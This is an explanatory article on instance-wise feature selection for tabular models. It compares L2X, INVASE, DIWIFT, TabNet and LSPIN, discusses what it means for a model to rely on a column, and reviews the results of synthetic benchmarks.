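# Instance-wise feature selection: what it shows about the inputs a tabular model relies on

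## What does it mean to ask which columns a model relied on for one row?

Instance-wise feature selection is a family of machine-learning methods that pick, for each row of a table, a small set of columns whose values should be enough for the prediction on that row. People use these methods to explain predictions. Suppose a bank's software declines a loan application that has forty columns. The method might report that two of them, a past bankruptcy and the applicant's current debt, were enough for the refusal. Whether this shows what the model relied on, as readers naturally assume, depends on what "relied on" means. The phrase has several meanings, and they can give different answers even for a single row and a very simple model.

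Tabular data is arranged like a spreadsheet. Each row is one case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column, or "feature", is one property of that case, such as age or income. Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) note in *SelectArena* that such data dominates many medical, industrial and scientific applications. Another column holds the label, which is what someone wants to predict. A predictor is a function that takes a row and returns a prediction, usually a probability for each possible label. The strongest current predictors are tuned gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that are already trained and work on new tables. Neither provides a readable list of the columns it relied on for a given prediction.

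Global feature selection, the older task, means picking one subset of columns for the whole table and discarding the rest. Schäfer and colleagues define it as finding, for a given model M, the subset S of at most k columns that maximises u_M(S), the usefulness of those columns to M. They compared 15 methods on 71 real datasets. The reasons for selecting features this way are mostly practical. For example, a clinic can't run every diagnostic test on every patient, so it needs to know which ones to keep.

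Instance-wise selection gives every row its own subset of columns. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Learning to Explain* as a way of interpreting models. Their method, L2X, picks the same number of columns in every row, while INVASE, the method of Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), lets the number vary as well. Diagnostic pathways can differ between patients, as Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) point out in *Hide&Seek*, and a single list of columns for all patients hides those differences. Instance-wise selection doesn't reduce the number of tests a patient needs, though, because in both L2X and INVASE the selector, the neural network that returns the subset, reads the whole row before it picks.

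A selection is a subset of the columns, while an attribution gives each column a score. LIME and SHAP are the most familiar attribution methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the row, runs the predictor on them, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients become the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the prediction when a column is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the columns. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats a selection as a coarse attribution whose scores are all ones and zeros. A selection doesn't rank the chosen columns, but its claim is easier to check, since a subset either is enough for the prediction or isn't. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method needs some convention, such as what it means for a column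 to be absent. Selection also needs a convention about absence, to define "enough for the prediction".

### The formal target

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, take their statement of the goal from Yoon and colleagues. For each row, find the smallest S such that

F(y | x_S) = F(y | x)

Here x is the row, y is its label, S is a set of columns, and x_S is the row's values in those columns. F is a joint probability distribution over rows and labels. F(y | x) is the probability of each label given the whole row, and F(y | x_S) is the probability of each label given only the row's values in S. F(y | x_S) is therefore the distribution of labels among all rows in the population that match this one on S, whatever their other columns contain. A set S that satisfies the equation is a sufficient subset for that row.

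The equation compares whole distributions, so S must reproduce the probabilities, not just the most likely label. If the chance of default is 0.9 given the full row but 0.6 given only the columns in S, then S fails, even though default is the more likely label in both cases. S must also be the smallest such set, because the set of all columns satisfies the equation trivially. Finding the smallest set exactly generally means checking every subset, as Covert and colleagues explain, and a table with only 30 columns has more than a billion subsets, so L2X and INVASE train a network to approximate the answer.

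A less obvious problem is that F(y | x_S) is an average. Suppose a model uses one column, region, which has three equally common values, and its predicted probability of default is 0.4 in the north, 0.5 in the midlands and 0.6 in the south. For an applicant from the midlands, the prediction given the region is 0.5. The prediction without the region is also 0.5, because that is the average over the three regions. The smallest sufficient subset for this row is therefore the empty set, even though region is the only column the model uses.

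Stricter definitions rule this out. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reviews several from the logic-based literature, including the "prime implicant" explanations of Shih, Choi and Darwiche: minimal subsets that make all the remaining columns irrelevant to the prediction. Under that definition the empty set fails in the midlands, since moving the applicant north changes the output. But these approaches need heavy automated reasoning. Requiring the equation to hold in every row at once, as global selection does, also removes the problem. *MinShap* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, a global subset predicts as well as the full table exactly when the label is independent of the other columns once the chosen ones are known. Instance-wise selection applies the requirement one row at a time, so a subset can qualify in a row just because an average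 happens to match the prediction there.

### Sufficient, necessary, relied on

Suppose the bank uses a crude model that declines an application if it shows a bankruptcy, arrears or both, and approves it otherwise. Bankruptcies and arrears each appear in half of all applications, independently of each other, so the model declines 75% of them. If an applicant has both, which columns did the model rely on?

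One possible meaning of "used" is sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* defines a version of this for any model f and subset of columns S. The columns in S keep the row's values, the others are filled with random draws from a reference distribution, and the model's output is averaged over those draws. S is sufficient if the average is within a small tolerance ε of the original output. For this applicant, the bankruptcy alone is sufficient, because the model refuses the application whatever the arrears column contains. The arrears alone are also sufficient. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient subset will return one of the two, but that criterion doesn't determine which.

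A subset S is necessary if the output falls back to the baseline when every column except S is kept. The baseline is the average output when no column is known, which here is a 75% chance of refusal. Without the bankruptcy, the arrears still force a refusal, so the bankruptcy is not necessary. Only the two columns together are necessary. In general, a subset can be sufficient without being necessary whenever the remaining columns also move the output away from the baseline.

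*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) uses a different notion of necessity, closer to the one in logic. Its probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with some property that get the outcome, and its probability of necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that have the property. The paper likens the pair to precision and recall. Every applicant with a bankruptcy is declined, so the probability of sufficiency is 1. A third of the declined applicants have no bankruptcy, so the probability of necessity is 2/3. Calling a column "necessary" is therefore ambiguous without a definition. The paper also shows that a column's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to a random subset of columns raises the subset's sufficiency. For the applicant with both marks, that value is 0.125 for each column, half the gap between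 75% and 100%.

The remaining meaning is reliance. A model relies on a column for a row if changing that column's value, with the others held fixed, can change its output. The applicant with both a bankruptcy and arrears would still be refused after clearing either one alone, so by this definition the model relies on neither column for this applicant, odd as that sounds. The oddity disappears for someone with only a bankruptcy, because the bankruptcy column is both the smallest sufficient subset and the only column whose change would reverse the decision.

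So the smallest sufficient subset can include a column the model didn't rely on (the applicant with two marks) and omit one it did (the midlands applicant). Both failures happen even with a perfect selector and no estimation error. A sufficient subset is useful to a doctor who wants a short justification for a diagnosis, but it is a poor answer for an auditor who wants to know whether postcode could have changed a decision. People who ask what a model relied on usually want to know the same kind of thing as the auditor.

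A model can also rely on a feature that has no causal effect on the real outcome. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant if setting it by intervention changes the distribution of the real outcome Y. Deleting a bankruptcy from a loan application may change the bank's decision, but it doesn't change the applicant's ability to repay.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

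The target does not specify where the labels come from. As Jethani and colleagues say, F(y | x) can be the population distribution behind the data or a trained model. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, separate the two cases and rightly object that the literature often blends them. In a data explanation, rows and labels both come from the population, and the selected columns are those that predict actual outcomes, such as who defaulted or fell ill. In a model explanation, the rows still come from the population, but the model supplies the labels. Puli and colleagues write this distribution as F(x)p_θ(y | x), where p_θ is the model with its trained parameters θ. Chen and colleagues set up L2X in this second way, drawing the response variable from the model under study.

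Explaining the data and explaining a model are easy to confuse because they use the same formula and software. Suppose two banks lend to the same population using different models. A selector trained on recorded defaults explains the defaults, and its explanation is the same for both banks, so it can't describe what either model does. To explain one bank's model, we have to train the selector on that model's outputs.

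Using the model's outputs still doesn't guarantee that the model relied on the selected columns. F(y | x_S) lets the absent columns vary as they do among rows that agree on S, so it keeps every correlation in the data. If one column is an exact copy of another and the model reads only the original, the copy is a sufficient substitute for the original even though the model never reads it.

The same problem caused a dispute about SHAP. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that when a column is dropped, its value should be drawn independently of the remaining columns, which breaks the correlations. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) illustrated the effect of this choice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health survey records for 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income ratio, blood pressure and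 waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. If the correlations are broken, the Shapley value of column i in a linear model is β_i(x_i − μ_i), the column's coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, so body mass index scores zero. Keeping the correlations gives body mass index credit even though it is not an input to the model.

They consider both versions useful, and their other two experiments support this. For a model of loan defaults, they set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked columns to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. Then they took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, and fitted a sparse linear model. This time the version that keeps correlations found more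 of the true genes. A loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist wants to find the true genes and doesn't much care which model was fitted. Breaking correlations also has a drawback, because the model has to be run on combinations of values that never occur, such as a very heavy person with a tiny waist.

### A table with three columns

Puli and colleagues use a small example with three columns, a, b and c. Each column is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The label is also 0 or 1. It equals a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. Explaining the label is a data explanation if this rule describes a population, and a model explanation if it describes a model's output.

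In a row with c = 1, the pair {a, c} is sufficient because the label doesn't depend on b. Someone who sees only those two values gives the label the same probabilities as someone who sees the whole row. Likewise, the pair {b, c} is sufficient in a row with c = 0. No single column is sufficient in any row.

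## How does a separately trained selector pick features for each row?

The rule behind the three-column table gives a sufficient pair for each row, but nobody knows the rule for a bank's table of forty columns. Finding a small sufficient subset without the rule requires the probability of each label given only the columns in S, for any subset S, and a way to choose S without trying every subset. L2X and INVASE get both by training two neural networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the whole row as input and returns a subset of columns. The predictor receives only the values in that subset and is trained to match either the label or the output of the model under study. The selector is trained to choose columns that let the predictor do this well.

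### L2X: a fixed number of columns

L2X needs a number k, the size of every subset, before it starts. Chen and colleagues consider this choice "best left in the hands of the user". Given k, the selector should maximise I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between the selected values and the model's output Y. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible selector picks, for each row x, the k columns that minimise

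E[ −log P(Y | x_S) | x ]

The expectation averages the log loss over the outputs that the model gives for the whole row. This loss is large when the selected columns make the actual output look unlikely.

In the three-column table, the row a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 has label 1 with probability 0.9. Its average log loss is 0.33 (in natural logarithms) given {a, c}, the same as given the whole row. The loss rises to 0.44 given a alone, because a matches the label only 70% of the time across the table, and to 0.69 given no columns. So L2X should return {a, c} when k = 2 and {a} when k = 1.

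Nobody can compute P(Y | x_S) directly for a complicated model, since it is an average over all the rows that match this one on S. L2X replaces it with a learned guess, Q_S(Y | x_S). For any guess,

E[log P(Y | x_S)] ≥ E[log Q_S(Y | x_S)]

and the two sides are equal only when the guess is exactly right. The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, meaning a computable quantity that can't exceed the one of interest. L2X pushes it up by improving the guess and the selection at the same time.

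L2X uses a single network g for all subsets of columns. Making a separate guess for each subset would be impractical, because forty columns contain 91,390 subsets of size four. The network always takes a full-length row, with zeros in place of the unselected values. A categorical column enters the network as a vector of numbers, and if the column is unselected, the whole vector is set to zero.

That leaves the choice itself. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs to know how a small change in the network's weights would change the loss. A column is either in the subset or out of it, so a small change usually makes no difference, and then all at once it does. L2X gets round this with the Gumbel-softmax trick. The selector gives each column i a probability p_i. L2X draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 for each column, turns it into noise G_i = −log(−log u_i), and computes

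C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ)

These weights are positive and add up to one. When the temperature τ is low (Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1), one column usually gets nearly all the weight, and column i gets the largest weight with probability p_i. This approximates a random draw of one column, but the weights change smoothly with p_i, so gradients can pass through them. To choose k columns, L2X makes k such draws independently and keeps each column's largest weight across the draws. Two draws can select the same column, so a mask may contain fewer than k columns during training.

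L2X multiplies the mask by the row, passes the product to g, and trains both networks to maximise the average of Σ_y P(y | x) log g_y, where g_y is the probability that g gives to label y. The formula uses the model under study only through P(y | x), its output on complete rows, so L2X learns which columns let g imitate the model. Reliance concerns whether the model's output changes when one column's value is changed, and L2X never checks this during training.

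After training, selection is no longer random. The selector computes one weight per column for a new row, and L2X returns the k columns with the largest weights. This takes one pass through a network, whereas LIME and the usual version of SHAP run the model thousands of times for each row.

### INVASE: a price for each column

Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, sets out INVASE in full. The method has no k. It begins with the equation for a sufficient subset and turns it into a trade-off, in which the selector minimises

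E_x[ KL( p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S) ) + λ|S| ]

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. |S| is the number of selected columns, and λ is the penalty per column, which the analyst sets.

Using this divergence instead of mutual information is mostly a change of notation, though Yoon lists it as one of three key differences from L2X. The divergence for a row equals L2X's average log loss minus the log loss given the whole row, and the second term doesn't depend on S. Ellinson and colleagues use the same step to rewrite the objective as a log loss. The two criteria therefore rank subsets of equal size in the same order for a given row. The main differences between the methods are in how they limit the number of columns and how they train.

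INVASE's selector gives each column its own probability of being selected, then decides whether to include it with a Bernoulli draw, so a mask can select any number of columns. The predictor receives the selected values, zeros in place of the others, and the mask, which it needs to distinguish hidden values from real zeros.

Coin tosses block gradients just as L2X's choice would, but INVASE doesn't smooth them. It borrows the actor-critic method from reinforcement learning, in which one network acts and another scores the action. For each training row, the selector draws a mask s. The predictor computes its log loss from the selected values, and a third network, the baseline, computes its own log loss from the whole row. The cost of the mask is

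(predictor's loss − baseline's loss) + λ|s|

INVASE then adjusts the selector's weights so that masks with a high selector loss become less likely in similar rows. It moves the weights against the gradient of log π(x, s), multiplied by that loss, where π(x, s) is the probability of drawing mask s for row x. Because INVASE differentiates the mask's probability and not the penalty, the penalty can be a count of the selected columns, which ordinary gradient descent couldn't handle. The predictor and the baseline learn in the usual way, each from its own loss.

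The baseline doesn't affect which columns are best, because the amount subtracted is the same for every mask of a given row. Suppose that even with the whole row visible, each of two labels is equally likely. Every mask for that row then has a log loss of about 0.69, and without a baseline, training would push the selector away from whichever mask it sampled. Subtracting the baseline's loss leaves only the loss added by hiding columns. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) notes that this reduces the variance of the estimated gradient without changing the objective. An analyst can also train the baseline separately, as Covert and colleagues point out.

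Learning from random draws is slow. When Ellinson and colleagues trained each method on 10,000 rows and explained another 10,000, L2X took three seconds and INVASE took an hour and nineteen minutes.

Yoon allows labels from either the dataset or a model, but the standard procedure trains on the dataset's labels. Covert and colleagues therefore regard INVASE's own predictor as the model it explains.

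### Who decides how long an explanation is?

The same row of the three-column table shows what λ does. The divergence is 0 for {a, c}, 0.116 for a alone and 0.368 for the empty set. Adding λ for each column gives the total cost:

| λ | {a, c} | {a} | no columns | cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.368 | {a, c} |
| 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.368 | {a} |
| 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.416 | 0.368 | no columns |

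All three lines use the same row and the same rule, but the explanation shrinks from two columns to none. Only the first choice is strictly sufficient. The first column dropped is c, a control-flow feature, meaning a column that decides which other columns matter.

In general, an ideal INVASE selector keeps a column only if it cuts the average log loss by more than λ. At λ = 0.1, the column has to raise the probability of the right label by roughly a tenth of its value, for example from 0.60 to 0.66. The selector would leave out a column with a smaller effect, even if the model relies on it.

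With L2X, the analyst directly sets the number of features to select. Chen and colleagues used ten words per review to explain a classifier of film reviews, and its predictions from those words matched its predictions from the full reviews more than 90% of the time. For a second classifier, they selected one sentence per review, and agreement was 84.4%. But because the number of words was fixed at ten for the first classifier, a reader can't tell from the highlighted words whether it needed three or thirty.

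INVASE's explanations vary with the row. Yoon applied it to 40,409 heart-failure patients, with 31 columns each, to predict death from any cause. The average selection probability was 42.5%, or about 13 columns per patient. It was 53% for patients with diabetes and 39% for those without. Because λ was the same for both groups, this gap suggests that predicting death takes more columns for diabetic patients. The average of 13 columns is much less informative, because a higher λ would have produced shorter lists.

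Newer methods also have a setting that controls how many columns are selected. Hide&Seek, by Ellinson and colleagues, gives each column a weight between 0 and 1 and selects those with weights above 0.5. Its penalty grows during training as λ_t = (t/T)²λ_max, where t is the current pass through the data and T is the last, so the network first learns to predict and later drops columns. The analyst still chooses λ_max, so a selection reported without its k or λ is hard to interpret, however accurate the selector is.

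### DIWIFT: does this value help a model learn?

*DIWIFT* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) drops sufficiency and builds its selector on influence functions. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how a small change to one training example would alter the model's loss on other examples. *DIWIFT* applies it to single cells of the table. For training row i and column k, φ_ik is the estimated change in total loss on a held-out validation set for each unit added to that cell.

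Removing a cell means lowering its value to zero. If φ_ik is negative, lowering the value would raise the validation loss, so DIWIFT keeps the cell. If φ_ik is zero or positive, the cell is useless or harmful, so DIWIFT removes it. Because DIWIFT selects cells by the sign of φ_ik, it doesn't need a preset number of features k or a penalty weight λ.

DIWIFT first trains a model on the full table. A self-attention network, which weighs the columns of a row against each other, then assigns each cell a selection probability. DIWIFT computes the influence values and adjusts the attention network to give higher probabilities to cells with negative values. Lowering a temperature parameter gradually moves the probabilities towards 0 or 1. DIWIFT then retrains the model on the selected values. Calculating exact influence values is impractical for large networks because the amount of computation grows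 with the cube of the number of parameters, so DIWIFT estimates them by sampling rows.

This score measures something different from L2X and INVASE. A high score means that training on the cell helps a model predict unseen rows, but the cell may not be enough to determine the prediction for its own row. An influence function also gives a linear estimate for small changes, so it may be inaccurate when deleting a value is a large change.

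DIWIFT rescales every numerical column to run from 0 to 1 and never selects a cell whose value is 0. If a column counts past bankruptcies, an applicant with none has a 0 there, so DIWIFT could never select the clean record as the reason for an approval.

Liu and colleagues judged DIWIFT mainly by how well it predicted, measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On synthetic data where one column determines which others are relevant, DIWIFT reached 0.785, against 0.782 for TabNet (a network with selection built in), 0.777 for INVASE, 0.687 for L2X and 0.700 for a model that used every column. To check whether DIWIFT picked the right columns, they plotted its selections for ten rows. The selections looked mostly right, but ten rows are too few to estimate how accurately it selects columns.

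### How well do selectors recover known columns?

Real tables don't come with a record of which columns determine each row's label, so researchers test selectors on synthetic ones. Chen and colleagues made four datasets with ten columns. In the one designed for instance-wise selection, the first column is near either +3 or −3, and its value determines whether the label depends on columns 2 to 5 or columns 6 to 9. They trained a neural network on each dataset and explained that network, reasoning that its low error rate meant it had found the true columns. L2X ranked those columns higher than its rivals did on the instance-wise dataset and one other, and it matched the best rival on the remaining two.

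Yoon's version has become the usual benchmark. It has eleven columns of independent, normally distributed numbers, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U). In the notation of Ellinson and colleagues:

- Syn1: U = X1·X2
- Syn2: U = X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4
- Syn3: U is a sum of four different curves, one each in X7, X8, X9 and X10
- Syn4: Syn1 if X11 is negative, otherwise Syn2
- Syn5: Syn1 if X11 is negative, otherwise Syn3
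- Syn6: Syn2 if X11 is negative, otherwise Syn3

Syn1 is hard because neither X1 nor X2 alone carries any information about the label. The last three sets are hard because X11 determines which other columns matter, so no single list of columns fits every row. In Yoon's tests, a global method based on tree ensembles identified the relevant columns perfectly in Syn1 to Syn3 but found only 55% of them in Syn4.

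The benchmark has two scores. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of relevant columns that the method selects, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of selected columns that are irrelevant. Ellinson and colleagues reran both selectors in 2026, with a slightly different formula for Syn3. Each cell below gives TPR / FDR in per cent, rounded:

| Dataset | L2X, Yoon | L2X, Ellinson and colleagues | INVASE, Yoon | INVASE, Ellinson and colleagues |
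|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 70 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 69 / 31 | 43 / 57 | 92 / 0 | 91 / 0 |
| Syn4 | 80 / 22 | 44 / 65 | 100 / 10 | 90 / 4 |
| Syn5 | 75 / 26 | 53 / 57 | 85 / 1 | 83 / 1 |
| Syn6 | 83 / 17 | 53 / 47 | 90 / 7 | 90 / 9 |

The rerun largely reproduced INVASE's results, apart from a drop in Syn4, but not L2X's. Part of L2X's gap in Syn4 and Syn5 may come from the number of features selected, since Yoon set k = 4 there and the rerun used k = 5. That can't explain Syn1, where L2X fell from a perfect score to less than one in three. Yoon also gives k = 4 for Syn1, but this must be a mistake, because only two columns are relevant and at least half of any four selections would be false.

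Selecting a fixed number of columns, k, for every row hurts L2X most when the number of relevant columns varies between rows. In Syn4, three columns matter when X11 is negative and five matter otherwise. With k = 5, at least 40% of the selections in the first group must be irrelevant, and Yoon measured 46%. With k = 3, L2X can find at most 60% of the relevant columns in the second group, and it found 57%. INVASE can select a different number of columns for each row, but about a quarter of its selections in the first group were still irrelevant, or roughly one extra column per row.

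Almost all of INVASE's misses on the switching datasets are failures to select X11. This is a side effect of training the selector and predictor together. REAL-X, the method of Jethani and colleagues, avoids it by training the predictor first.

These tables are also easy because they have few columns and no correlations. When Yoon added 89 columns of pure noise, L2X's TPR on Syn1 fell to 6%, while INVASE's TPR on Syn4 fell to 66% and its FDR rose to 41%. Ellinson and colleagues kept the formulas but took the columns from 30,000 real credit-card customers, using age as the switch. These customers' bills and payments are highly correlated from month to month. INVASE's TPR on Syn4 was then 58% and its FDR 31%. Hide&Seek had a higher TPR of 87%, but a third of the columns it selected were irrelevant.

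Even so, high scores on this benchmark are weak evidence about which inputs a model relies on. The answer key lists the columns in the formula that generated the labels, and Yoon trained INVASE on those labels, with no separate model to explain, so the test measures how well the selector explains the data. Chen and colleagues explained a trained network, but they assumed without checking that it used the true columns.

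The answer key doesn't quite match INVASE's objective either. In Syn1, a row where X1·X2 is close to zero has a predicted probability close to 0.5, which is also the average over all rows. The empty set is then almost sufficient, as it was for the midlands applicant. At λ = 0.1, selecting both columns adds a penalty of 0.2, and it reduces the loss by that much only when the product is beyond about ±1.4, which is true of a minority of rows. A selector that minimised the objective perfectly at this λ would pick nothing in most rows and score poorly against the answer key. INVASE picked both columns nearly everywhere. Either its λ was much smaller, or its network learned to pick the columns in rows where they matter and also picked them in rows where they don't. In the second case, the selections describe the table as a whole more than each row.

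On real data, Yoon evaluated INVASE by predictive performance instead. For three-year mortality in the heart-failure patients, the AUC was 0.722 with INVASE and 0.720 without it. For ten-year mortality from prostate cancer in another dataset, the AUC was 0.673 with INVASE and 0.657 without it. These small gains show that the discarded values weren't needed for prediction, but not whether another model trained on all the columns would have ignored them.

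Researchers still use both selectors as baselines. Ellinson and colleagues tested Hide&Seek against L2X, INVASE, REAL-X, LIME and SHAP. *Unsupervised Dynamic Feature Selection for Robust Latent Spaces in Vision Tasks* (2025) names L2X, INVASE, TabNet and LSPIN as the four leading works on selecting features for individual samples, and *DynaTab* (Habib, Doretto and Adjeroh, 2026) cites INVASE and LSPIN among the selectors for tabular data. L2X scored poorly in the 2026 rerun, so it is an easy baseline for a new method to beat.

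*Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (2025) compares its method with L2X and INVASE. It keeps L2X's Gumbel-softmax sampling and fixed k but changes the objective to I(X_S; Y | X_rest), the information that the selected columns add once all the others are known. This is closer to measuring whether the selected columns are necessary than whether they are sufficient. If a column has an exact copy among the unselected ones, it adds no information and scores zero, whereas L2X could select either copy.

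## How do models with built-in selection report which features they used?

L2X explains a finished model that doesn't use the selections to make its predictions. A model with built-in selection picks columns for each row and predicts from them, using a mask to keep the other columns' values from reaching the predictor. The designers of these models therefore describe the masks as faithful by design, meaning that the listed columns can't differ from the ones the model used. That is true of the predictor, but the component that chooses the columns usually reads the whole row.

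### TabNet: selection in steps

Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, built a neural network that makes each prediction in a series of decision steps, typically between three and ten. Each step has its own mask over the columns, and the masks differ from row to row. At step i, TabNet computes the mask as

M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · h_i(a[i−1]))

Here a[i−1] is information from the previous step, and h_i is a small trained layer that turns it into a score for each column. P[i−1] adjusts the scores of columns that TabNet has already used. Sparsemax converts the scores into nonnegative weights that add up to one. It resembles the more common softmax function, but it can give a column a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, softmax gives 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, while sparsemax gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

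TabNet then multiplies the row by the mask, processes the result and splits the output into d[i], which contributes to the prediction, and a[i], which helps choose the next mask. After the last step, TabNet sets the negative entries of every d[i] to zero, adds up the results across the steps and applies one linear layer to get the prediction.

The term that discourages reuse is a product over the steps so far:

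P[i] = (γ − M[1]) · (γ − M[2]) · … · (γ − M[i])

If γ is 1.5 and the first mask puts all its weight on one column, TabNet multiplies that column's score by 0.5 and every other column's score by 1.5 at the second step. A lower γ discourages reuse more strongly. At γ = 1, the score of a fully used column becomes zero, but sparsemax can still give that column some weight if the other scores are low too. Arık and Pfister are therefore not quite right that γ = 1 forces TabNet to use each column at only one step. A separate penalty on the entropy of the masks pushes each mask to concentrate on a few columns.

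TabNet combines the step masks into one importance score per column by taking a weighted sum. The weight of step i is η[i], the sum of the positive entries of d[i], so steps with a larger output count for more. TabNet then rescales the scores to add up to one. For the row a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 from the three-column table, if the first step selects only c and has η = 1, and the second selects only a and has η = 3, then a scores 0.75, b scores 0 and c scores 0.25.

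This sum can hide a control-flow feature. If d[1] has no positive entries, η[1] is zero, and Arık and Pfister reason that the columns of that step contributed nothing to the decision. But the step also produced a[1], which helps choose the second mask. If a TabNet uses column c only to decide between columns a and b, c could score zero even though changing it would change which column the model uses next. The separate step masks would still show c, so they are worth reporting alongside the sum.

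On Syn4, one of TabNet's masks focused on X11, the switching column that INVASE tends to miss. For this result, Arık and Pfister trained on ten million rows instead of the 10,000 they used to measure accuracy, because the larger set produced sharper masks. They also report results on a real mushroom dataset, where odour alone predicts edibility with more than 98.5% accuracy. TabNet gave odour 43% of the total importance, while LIME and two other explanation methods gave it less than 30%. This is weak evidence, because the correct share is unknown. The other columns could add at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, yet TabNet gave them 57% of the importance.

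### LSPIN and LLSPIN: a gate for each column

Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, wanted a neural network that works on medical tables with few patients and thousands of columns. Their model, LSPIN, consists of a gating network and a predictor, which they train together. For each column d of a row, LSPIN computes a gate

z_d = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ_d + ε_d))

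The gating network takes the whole row as input and outputs a number μ_d between −1 and 1 for each feature d. To compute the feature's gate, LSPIN adds 0.5 and random noise ε_d to μ_d, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. LSPIN multiplies each value in the row by its gate and passes the products to the predictor. After training, LSPIN drops the noise, so a gate is fully closed if μ_d is −0.5 or less, fully open if μ_d is 0.5 or more, and partly open in between.

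The noise allows gradient descent to reopen closed gates. Without it, a gate with μ_d below −0.5 would stay at zero, because a small change in the network's weights would not open it. With the noise, even a gate with μ_d = −1 opens in 16% of training draws, so the network can still learn to use that column. The noise also makes the penalty smooth. The penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates, and each gate's chance of being open rises gradually, from 16% at μ_d = −1 to 84% at 0 and 99.9% at 1. LSPIN can therefore be trained with ordinary gradient descent instead of INVASE's actor-critic method. An optional second penalty pushes similar rows towards similar gates.

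In LLSPIN, the predictor is linear. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a table of five columns and two groups of rows:

- Group 1: y = −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃
- Group 2: y = −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅

A single set of coefficients, (−2, 1, −0.5, 1, −2), works for both groups if the model opens the first three gates for group 1 and the last three for group 2. LLSPIN found the right gates from only ten training rows, without group labels. When Yang and colleagues changed the coefficient of x₃ to +0.5 in group 2, they had to switch to the non-linear LSPIN, because a gate can shrink a coefficient but can't reverse its sign.

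They also compared selectors on classification tasks with fewer than 2,000 training rows. E1, E2 and E3 are versions of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 with no randomness in the labels. E4 has 50 columns, 46 of them noise, and two groups of rows. The label depends on x₁ and x₂ in one group and on x₃ and x₄ in the other. The F1 scores below equal 1 when the selected columns match the answer key exactly, and fall when a selector misses relevant columns or includes irrelevant ones.

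| Method | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| INVASE | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| L2X | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| LLSPIN | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| LSPIN | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

TabNet also predicted poorly here, with 54.5% accuracy on E1, so it seems to need far more data than most medical tables contain to produce masks as clean as those on Syn4. LLSPIN's low scores on E1 and E3 are less surprising, because the labels there depend on products and squares of columns.

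LLSPIN did well on real tables such as TOX-171, a biomedical dataset with 5,748 columns and four classes. Yang and colleagues trained it on 136 rows, and it was right 92.6% of the time, using a median of six columns per row. XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosted tree model, was right 67.4% of the time, and the lasso, a linear model that uses the same columns for every row, was right 87.7% of the time.

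### Does a closed gate mean the model ignored the column?

The argument for faithfulness is that a closed gate multiplies the column's value by zero, so the predictor receives the same input whatever that value is. In LLSPIN, a reader can multiply the open columns by their coefficients and reproduce the prediction by hand. Gating also solves one problem with L2X, which can select a column the model doesn't use if it is an exact copy of one the model does use. If LSPIN opens the copy's gate, the copy's value entered the predictor.

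But the argument holds the gates fixed, and the gates depend on the row. LLSPIN's prediction is a constant plus

Σ_j θ_j · z_j(x) · x_j

where θ_j is the coefficient of column j. The row x appears twice, once as the value x_j and once inside the gate z_j(x). Closing a column's gate removes its value from the sum, but the gating network still reads that value when it sets all the other gates.

Suppose a bank's model opens the gates for salary and debt when an applicant has an employer, and the gates for turnover and debt when the applicant is self-employed. The gate for employment status can stay closed for everyone. The model's report would then never list employment status, even though changing it would make the model use a different formula.

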